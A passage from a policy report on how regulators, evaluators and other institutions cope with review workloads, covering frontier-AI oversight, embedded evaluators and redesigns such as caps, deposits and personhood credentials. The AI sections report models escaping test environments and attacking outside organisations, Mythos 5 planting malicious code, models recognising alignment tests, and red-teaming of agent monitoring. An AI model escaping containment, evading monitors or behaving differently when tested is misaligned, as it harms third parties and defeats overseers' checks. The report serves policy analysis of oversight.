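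The database relies on platforms' own reports and doesn't contain the posts. It can show that a platform removed twice as many videos as usual, but not whether the removals were right. It also leaves out harmful posts that a platform decided to keep. To estimate error rates, a regulator would need random samples of both removed and remaining posts. Users can challenge a removal through the platform's complaints system, and the Act forbids platforms to decide these complaints by software alone. Human review then covers only disputed decisions, which keeps the workload manageable, but people who don't complain benefit only if the platform also corrects the rule that caused the mistake.

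## Regulators of frontier AI: testing at the pace of release

Regulators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have few models to check because only a handful of companies build them, and each releases only a few a year. But a thorough assessment takes weeks or months, and the company often releases a newer version before anyone has published the results.

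Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 by June 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Fable is the public version of a model called Mythos (Brennan Center, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the models Anthropic had as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 113 days later and in the same month as Fable 5.2. The table lists some of the year's releases alongside the work of regulators and evaluators.

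| 2026 | Models | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | | US order asks for voluntary access before release |
| 12 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already out | US government imposes export controls on both |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted users | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return | |
| 2 August | | EU gains power to fine developers |
| September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | |
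| October | | EU asks OpenAI and Anthropic about security breaches |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | METR reports on Anthropic's July models |
| December | | EU still assessing the companies' replies |

The main rules set the following time limits and starting dates.

| Rule | Time limit or starting date |
|---|---|
| US government access before release | Up to 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act: reports of critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
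| California's SB 53: the same kind of report | 15 days, since January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315: yearly independent audits | From 2028 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Only the American access period limits how long officials have to test a model. The other rules bind companies, and a report that arrives within 72 hours can still go unread for weeks.

A reporting deadline also does not help if the developer has not noticed the incident. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes several ways an AI agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting, but also wants officials to have the power to investigate serious incidents and see how companies use models internally. Officials could then look for incidents themselves.

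Yearly audits, by contrast, are too infrequent to cover each new version. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 between June and November, so a new version appeared about every two and a half months. At that rate, nearly five versions would appear between audits. An audit of how a company monitors and approves its models would stay useful longer than an audit of any one model.

### The EU's first enforcement case

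The EU has some of the strongest legal powers over frontier models. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can investigate a developer and fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It can also test models itself and restrict their sale.

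The first case concerns two security failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the incident the UN's scientific panel later examined. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

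About five months will therefore have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the start of a formal investigation. The Commission lost some of that time because it did not yet have enforcement powers in July. A decision on fines would come later still, and by then both companies will probably have replaced the models involved. An investigation can still change how a company contains its next model, but it is too slow for deciding whether that model is safe to release.

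The Commission may not have the power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to assess risks includes the risks of its internal research. If that argument fails, a model could attack outside organisations for months before the Act's main safeguards applied to it.

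That gap matters because some serious risks arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot tell whether the company's monitoring covers all internal uses of the model.

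The AI Office also has a small staff for such a broad job. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 people in five units, only one of which dealt with AI safety. Others worked on subjects such as robotics and support for innovation. Two investigations at once would take lawyers and technical experts away from checking new models.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

A lack of capacity has already delayed another part of the Act, its duties for high-risk systems, which include the human oversight that Article 14 requires. For uses such as deciding benefit claims, the EU has moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it has moved the date by a year, to 2 August 2028.

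European standards bodies were behind schedule on the technical standards that turn general duties, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into tests a company can run. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, each company has to work out what the law requires, and each regulator has to judge the answer separately. Many EU countries had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce these rules.

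The delay avoids a queue of systems that nobody is ready to check, but it also leaves people without the new protections while public bodies and companies keep using the systems. The extra time will help only if the standards are finished and the authorities hire enough people. Otherwise, the same problem will return in December 2027 with more systems in use.

### Voluntary access and export controls in the United States

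President Trump's order of 2 June asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned 19 days later, Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

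OpenAI's turn came two weeks after Anthropic's. Under pressure from the administration, it released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default but was the best way to reach a wider release.

A licence is permission that someone needs before acting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, whatever its wording. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion and reports that the administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

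The government didn't need a formal permit system because it already had export controls. After it used them against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit system without a basis in existing law. That may be true of a formal system, but when a company cooperates with a request, the courts have no dispute to rule on.

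This system can act much faster than the EU's, but companies cannot easily predict what it will do. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, as saying the government did no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell which test results would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because of a real danger.

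### What evaluators can do in 30 days

In the first few days, evaluators can run existing tests, such as sets of hacking tasks or questions about dangerous chemicals. With several weeks, they can write new tests, let AI agents work on long tasks and search for ways around a model's safeguards. In METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring, two researchers with deep access worked for three weeks. That was enough time to find weaknesses, but finding none would have been much weaker evidence that the monitoring was sound.

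Suppose six evaluators spend a 30-day access period reading transcripts of an AI agent at work. If each reads for seven hours a day on 21 working days and spends five minutes on each transcript, together they could read about 10,600. If the agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. After release, an agent that handled a million tasks a day would do it about ten times a day. Evaluators can use AI to search many more transcripts, but they have to check how often the AI misses a problem.

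Examining how developers trained a model takes longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has assigned six people to a four-month assessment at OpenAI. That is 24 person-months of work, so finishing in 30 days would take about 24 people, even if they could divide the work perfectly. A team that needs four months per assessment can complete three a year, while Anthropic, at its recent pace, would produce nearly five versions.

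The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the most experienced government evaluators. It tests models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, an average of about one every three and a half weeks. Each evaluation may have taken longer than that, because several teams can work at once.

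The British government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million when it launched in 2023. In 2024, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By comparison, METR reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. That is about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, so a shortage of qualified people may limit its growth more than a shortage of money. Governments compete for the same specialists against AI companies that can pay far more.

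### When a model suspects a test

More time doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In a UK evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment test checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The rate of bad behaviour that such a test measures is

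a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and r₂ is its rate in the others.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and behaves well in all of them, then misbehaves in four of the other 40. The measured misbehavior rate would be 0.4%, but the rate in ordinary use could be 10% if the model never suspected a test there. If the model had also behaved well in those 40 runs, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 7.5% for that rate, compared with 0.3% if it had not suspected a test in any of the 1,000 runs.

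A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, in which Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need to know both to adjust the test results.

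The effect can go in either direction. In July, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real, which is sensible because a model that mistakes the real world for a test can do serious harm.

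Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models getting better at recognising tests. Comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't would help only partly, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most extreme.

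### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently. Anthropic began doing this in October with six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Evaluators with this access don't have to wait for a finished model, and they can see which internal tests a company has run but not published.

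Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or criminals. METR can see the evidence and publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model designs. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

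Two METR reports from November show how much evidence redactions can remove. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from these reports, not just the categories it announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

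METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

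In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges traces part of METR's funding to an organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR far too small to oversee a company with thousands of employees.

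METR's willingness to question Anthropic's warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't address Gyges's strongest point, that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report. A law could give outside assessors the same protection and require them to meet the independence standards that accountants follow.

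### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

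| | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Redactions; limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

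Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who knows about a problem is less likely to mention it if OpenAI will learn about the conversation.

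Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers will therefore at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

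The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive those findings. Outside assessors are most useful for these models because nobody else can test them. The public could learn that a released model behaves well without learning that a stronger internal model does not.

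METR has more freedom at OpenAI in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz considers its role close to contract work. Goodfire's work is not public oversight, though it may still make OpenAI's models safer.

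OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. If these companies all want the same few organisations, each assessment may become shallower.

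### Slowing development to the pace of checking

Hiring more evaluators increases review capacity, and developers could reduce the amount to review by building more powerful models more slowly. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

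Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments,

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

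Companies could agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below a certain figure until their monitoring catches 99% of planted misbehaviour. The length of any delay would depend on when the safeguards were ready, and could range from no time at all to several years.

Perplexity is a better basis for a limit on AI models than computing power in one respect. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow ever more capable models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

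Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit:

- **It misses much of what makes a model capable.** Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems, which can make it far more capable without changing the original score.
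- **Companies could game it.** A company that wanted to stay above the limit could, for example, train its model on text unlike the text in the test. The model would score worse without being less useful.
- **It would change how companies train models.** A limit on the first stage would give them a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

Using several measures at once would make gaming harder, and Pachocki's proposal allows for measurements besides perplexity. Companies would also have to measure whether their ability to understand and monitor AI had improved enough, which may be harder because a model that recognises tests can make that ability look better than it is. A company that judged its own safeguards would have a strong commercial reason to find them adequate.

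### Competition and the power to stop a release

Voluntary limits are fragile because a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't, but a law could bind every developer in a country. In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would resolve the objection that a company can send its assessors away. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at its recent pace Anthropic would release about seven more versions in that time.

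An American law would not bind developers in China. RANE warns that US restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The strength of this objection depends on the restriction. A 30-day check before release would do little harm to a developer with a lead of several months, but a long halt could eliminate that lead. Limits on releases also differ from limits on development, since a company that cannot sell a model may still use it to build the next one.

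The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, objects to giving officials this much power. A company earns nothing from a model until it can release the model, so an administration that controls releases can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on what the model may say. The institute compares this with the Chinese government's veto over AI products. The risk is greatest where officials decide case by case under unpublished rules, as they have in the US since June.

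Published tests, written reasons and a right to appeal would make such pressure easier to detect and challenge. A law would also have to settle what happens when evaluators run out of time. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed agency will let untested models through. If the company has to wait, the same agency can delay a harmless model for months, and a government that wants leverage over the company has a reason to keep the agency understaffed.

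## Redesigns: limits, deposits, identity checks, AI screening and automatic stops

Regulators, courts, journals and benefit offices all need a rule for when more work arrives than they can check. Most proposals use one of the following tools, which burden different people.

| Redesign | Effect on the number of submissions | Effect on their complexity | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Stops a few people from sending a lot | None, unless the limit covers length | Heavy submitters |
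| Deposits | Deters weak claims | None, unless the price rises with length | People who lose or have no cash |
| Identity checks | Stops one person from posing as many | None | Everyone who has to enrol |
| AI screening | Sorts submissions faster | Makes long ones quicker to check | The institution, and people it wrongly rejects |
| Automatic stops | Interrupts a sudden surge | None | Anyone who needs an answer during the stop |

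### Capping what reviewers receive

*Flow-by-Flow*, by the researcher Hiroki Naito, makes the most detailed case for limits. It starts from a condition for meaningful review:

N × t ≤ C

where N is the number of submissions in a period, t is the time each one needs and C is the reviewing time available. Once the work exceeds C, reviewers must skip some submissions or rush them, and approval becomes nominal. Naito cites a study of US patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

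The rest of the argument concerns growth. If capacity is s times the current workload and stays fixed while the workload grows by a fraction g each year, the institution reaches its limit after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years

An office working at half its capacity (s = 2), with work growing 30% a year, is full in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff buys only another 2.6 years, while a limit that stopped the growth would keep the office below capacity indefinitely. Naito concludes that hiring can only postpone overload and that institutions have to control the inflow, in three ways:

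1. **A score for each submission.** Software counts features such as pages, claims and references, without judging the content. It divides each count by the median for older submissions, treats anything below the median as 1, and multiplies the results. A patent application with twice the usual length and three times the usual number of claims scores 6.
2. **A cap on reviewing time.** Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week between them, and unfinished work stays in the queue.
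3. **A price for exceeding the limits.** People who send too many submissions, or very complex ones, must pay with their own time.

To show that the third part is possible, Naito imagines an office where people wait two hours per submission, or longer if the score is far above the threshold (16 hours at eight times the threshold). Naito chose time because people's wealth varies far more than the hours in their day, but doesn't recommend this version, which would be especially hard on disabled people and those who live far away. A company could also hire people to wait. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait would cost $60, which would deter someone who expects $20 from each claim but not a company that expects $10,000 from a patent.

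### Testing the case for a cap

The argument assumes that the workload grows by a steady percentage for years. The entry rule from the first section suggests that growth could slow, because cheaper filing brings in a limited group of people who previously found it too expensive. Once they have filed, demand levels off unless AI becomes still cheaper or lets each person file more. If demand does level off, a single increase in staff may be enough. *Organization Science* kept up with 42% more submissions by roughly doubling its editors. A sudden burst is harder to handle by hiring. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI.

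Naito also assumes that AI cannot increase capacity fast enough, because people would have to verify its checks. But people could verify a random sample, which takes far less time than repeating every check. Naito's mathematics shows that an institution never becomes overloaded if its capacity grows as fast as its workload.

Naito simulated 100,000 combinations of growth rates and other conditions, and the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. The weakest assumption is that a limit on submissions per person also limits the total, which in these simulations never rises above twice its starting level. But submissions to STOC more than doubled in the first year of its five-paper cap, and the number of papers under review at ICLR more than doubled under its new quotas. If the total can keep rising, the median delay falls to one year.

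The score may also stop working. An LLM can shorten a document to fit any page limit while making it denser and no easier to check. If people learn to get around the score within about six years, the full design does the same as or worse than hiring alone in most of the simulations. Naito thinks they might learn within one or two years. Running the score takes staff time, so in a field with moderate growth, a score that people evade within two years leaves the institution worse off more often than better off.

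Simple limits on verified submitters are the more robust part of the proposal. The preprint site arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month in 2026. But even under the full design, half of all demand still exceeds capacity ten years into the typical simulation, compared with 82% under hiring alone. The institution then has to choose whom to turn away or keep waiting.

Openly limiting how many submissions an institution accepts is better than letting quality fall unnoticed. Journals can set such limits fairly easily, but courts cannot because people have a right to sue. Patent offices face legal obstacles too. In 2007 the US office limited applicants to 25 claims per application as of right, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a legal challenge.

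### A deposit that people lose if they fail

A deposit asks people to risk money on their own claim. Suppose a person pays a deposit D and gets it back only if the claim succeeds. The entry rule becomes

p × V − (1 − p) × D > c

where p is again the chance of success, V its value and c the cost of preparing the claim. The following figures show the expected gain from a $1,000 claim that costs $5 to prepare with an LLM.

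| Chance of success | No charge | $50 deposit | $50 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15 | −$34 | −$35 |
| 10% | $95 | $50 | $45 |
| 50% | $495 | $470 | $445 |
| 90% | $895 | $890 | $845 |

The deposit raises the lowest chance of success at which filing pays from 0.5% to 5.2%, so the 2% claim is no longer worth filing but the 50% claim is still well worth it. A fee of the same size deters almost the same claims, but it costs someone with a 90% chance of success $50, while the deposit costs them $5 on average.

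This calculation assumes that everyone can find $50. Someone with $30 left until payday cannot file the 50% claim, despite an expected gain of $470. If the decision takes six months, claimants who do pay go without the money for that long. People who can barely pay may not risk a 10% claim, because it has an expected gain of $50 but loses the deposit nine times out of ten. A company that files 1,000 such claims can expect to make about $50,000 and can easily absorb the individual losses. The deposit could therefore shift claims from individuals to companies.

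Waiving the deposit for poor people would let them file, but their threshold would fall back to 0.5%, and staff would have to check incomes. Charging people only after they fail would remove the need for cash in advance. The charge would still deter people who couldn't afford to lose, and the institution would struggle to collect it from them.

A deposit also has to rise with the amount at stake. For a $100,000 claim with a 2% chance of success, it would have to exceed about $2,000 to make filing unprofitable, and far fewer people can raise that much. A flat deposit costs the same for a two-page letter as for a 4,000-page one. The European Patent Office charges extra for each patent claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th. When the office raised its claim charges in 2008, applicants included fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that *Flow-by-Flow*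 cites.

Deposits are less fair when decisions are unreliable. In the simulation of ICLR 2027 by Arbuzov and colleagues, reviewers rejected a quarter of the best tenth of papers. If rejection meant losing the deposit, people who submitted excellent papers would often lose money through bad luck. An institution that kept the deposits would also profit from each rejection. It could instead return the money unless a reviewer found the submission frivolous, but reviewers would then have another decision to make.

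Deposits work better for journals and commercial information requests than for benefit claims or complaints to the Housing Ombudsman, which upholds most of the cases it decides.

### Proving that someone is a person without a name

A limit per person works only if nobody can open many accounts. An institution could ask everyone for a passport, but it would then hold a record of who complained or commented. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid creating that record. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each eligible person one digital credential. The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, and that pseudonym stays the same whenever the person returns.

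The website can therefore accept one comment per person without learning anyone's name. Two websites cannot tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same person, even if they share data with each other and the issuer. The method relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement such as "I hold a valid credential" without revealing anything else. A nurse who fears her employer could be counted as supporting a rule without trusting an agency to keep her name secret.

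Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, explains how to build something similar from the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026:

1. The wallet proves to a registered issuer that its owner has an official identity credential.
2. The owner's browser creates random tokens and disguises them. The issuer signs a fixed number, k, without being able to read them.
3. The browser removes the disguise, and the signatures remain valid.
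4. The browser spends one token at a website, which checks the signature and rejects any token it has seen before.

The issuer counts how many tokens it signs for each pseudonym, rather than each name, and cannot recognise the tokens when people use them. A token shows the website only that a person vouched for the visitor. If a site accepts tokens from several issuers, their quotas add up, so one person with ten tokens from each of three issuers could appear as 30 visitors.

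One person can still exceed this limit, because current rules for the wallets let an owner create several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym can collect another set of tokens. Porcelli also acknowledges that a government running an issuer could see who had enrolled, though not which sites they visited. A person's internet address can still link their visits unless they hide it with a tool such as Tor.

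World, a company-backed project, instead scans people's irises to check that each person enrols only once. It says it has verified about 18 million people, and in October it launched tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). The privacy risk is higher because people can't replace their irises if the data leak. Data protection regulators in countries including Brazil, Kenya and Spain have investigated the project, and some have fined it or demanded that it delete data (IAPP, *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology*, 2025).

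None of these systems can stop people from lending or selling their credentials. *zk-X509* (2026), a paper on digital identity, describes this as a limit of all credential systems, since no cryptography can stop a willing owner from sharing. Users of an earlier system, Idena, have already rented out their keys. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise finds that the guarantees of such systems hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share what they were given.

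A personhood check can still make deception much more expensive. If people charged $5 to lend a credential for one comment, 20,000 fake comments would cost $100,000. The 2017 net neutrality campaign paid 49 cents per comment, and at that rate 20,000 comments would cost $9,800. But the check would exclude some honest people, such as those without a smartphone or official papers. Adler and colleagues list unequal access and the power issuers would gain among the main risks.

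Identity checks would add little in courts, which already know who their plaintiffs are, and they can't reduce a surge that comes from thousands of real people.

### AI writing against AI screening

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in 2023 because it was receiving so many AI-written stories. It later reopened, saying it could separate them from human work. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders use the magazine as an example of an arms race that neither side can win, in which writers and institutions use the same technology and each responds to the other's improvements. They doubt that any editor or tool will keep being able to tell human writing from AI writing. A magazine that wants only human work may have to accept stories only from authors it trusts.

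Schneier and Sanders accept some uses of AI writing. Wealthy people have always been able to pay for help with a job application or a letter to a politician, and AI gives everyone else similar help. The harm comes when applicants lie about their experience, or when a lobbyist sends many letters and passes them off as the views of separate people. They argue that power distinguishes good uses from bad ones, meaning whether AI helps ordinary people take part or helps a powerful group misrepresent the public.

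Whether a submission is deceptive is a more practical test than how much power its sender has. A large company can openly submit an accurate AI-written comment without misleading anyone, and the Brazilians who sent fake medical certificates were deceptive despite having little power. An AI-text detector cannot measure either deception or power, because an honest letter and a fake one may contain the same words. Institutions need to check the facts that would make a submission deceptive, such as whether the sender exists and whether a doctor issued the certificate.

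Whether screening can keep working also depends on what it checks. Suppose an AI screen judges how convincing a text is, and each rewrite of a weak submission has a 10% chance of getting through. If the chances are independent, someone who can test 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding one that passes, though its argument may be no better. If the screen instead checks whether cited court cases exist, a filer can pass only by citing real cases or none, which is what the court wants.

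Lovén similarly argues that AI gives checkers a lasting advantage when they can compare a claim with something outside the text, such as a calculation or a data file, but helps authors just as much when checkers judge the quality of the writing. Even a simple badge needs to be backed by checks. Researchers tested 14 articles with open-data badges from one journal issue and could fully reproduce the results of only one article.

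An arms race can leave both sides better off even if neither wins. If AI helps more people write clear complaints and helps staff find the relevant facts in them, the office can serve more people. Schneier and Sanders therefore favour giving institutions AI tools too. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the capacity these tools add grows as AI improves, while some barriers become weaker. Giving staff AI tools is also the only redesign discussed here that directly shortens the work on a long submission.

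The institution pays for the screening tools and comes to depend on their supplier. The harm is greater for people whom the software wrongly rejects, and they may not know that it made a mistake. Staff should read a random sample of the rejections as well as the submissions that passed, because otherwise they won't find those mistakes.

### How stock markets stop themselves

For years, stock markets have had rules that act faster than people can. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was already down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. It fell roughly another 5.5% in the next five minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

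WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders' programs rapidly bought and resold the contracts, volume rose, so the first program sold faster. Some shares traded for a penny on the afternoon of May 6, and others for $100,000.

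At 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange for E-mini contracts, stopped trading in them for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised. Regulators published their full findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The safeguard could act in time because price movements triggered it, and nobody had to explain them first.

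US markets now have several layers of protection:

- **Market-wide halts.** If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The SEC rules apply the shorter halts only before 3:25 p.m.
- **Price bands.** Each share may trade only within a set percentage of its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that trading pauses when the price reaches certain levels.
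- **Pre-trade risk checks.** Brokers' software checks each order before it reaches an exchange. It blocks orders that exceed a client's credit limit or look like mistakes, such as an order for a million shares from a client who normally buys a thousand.

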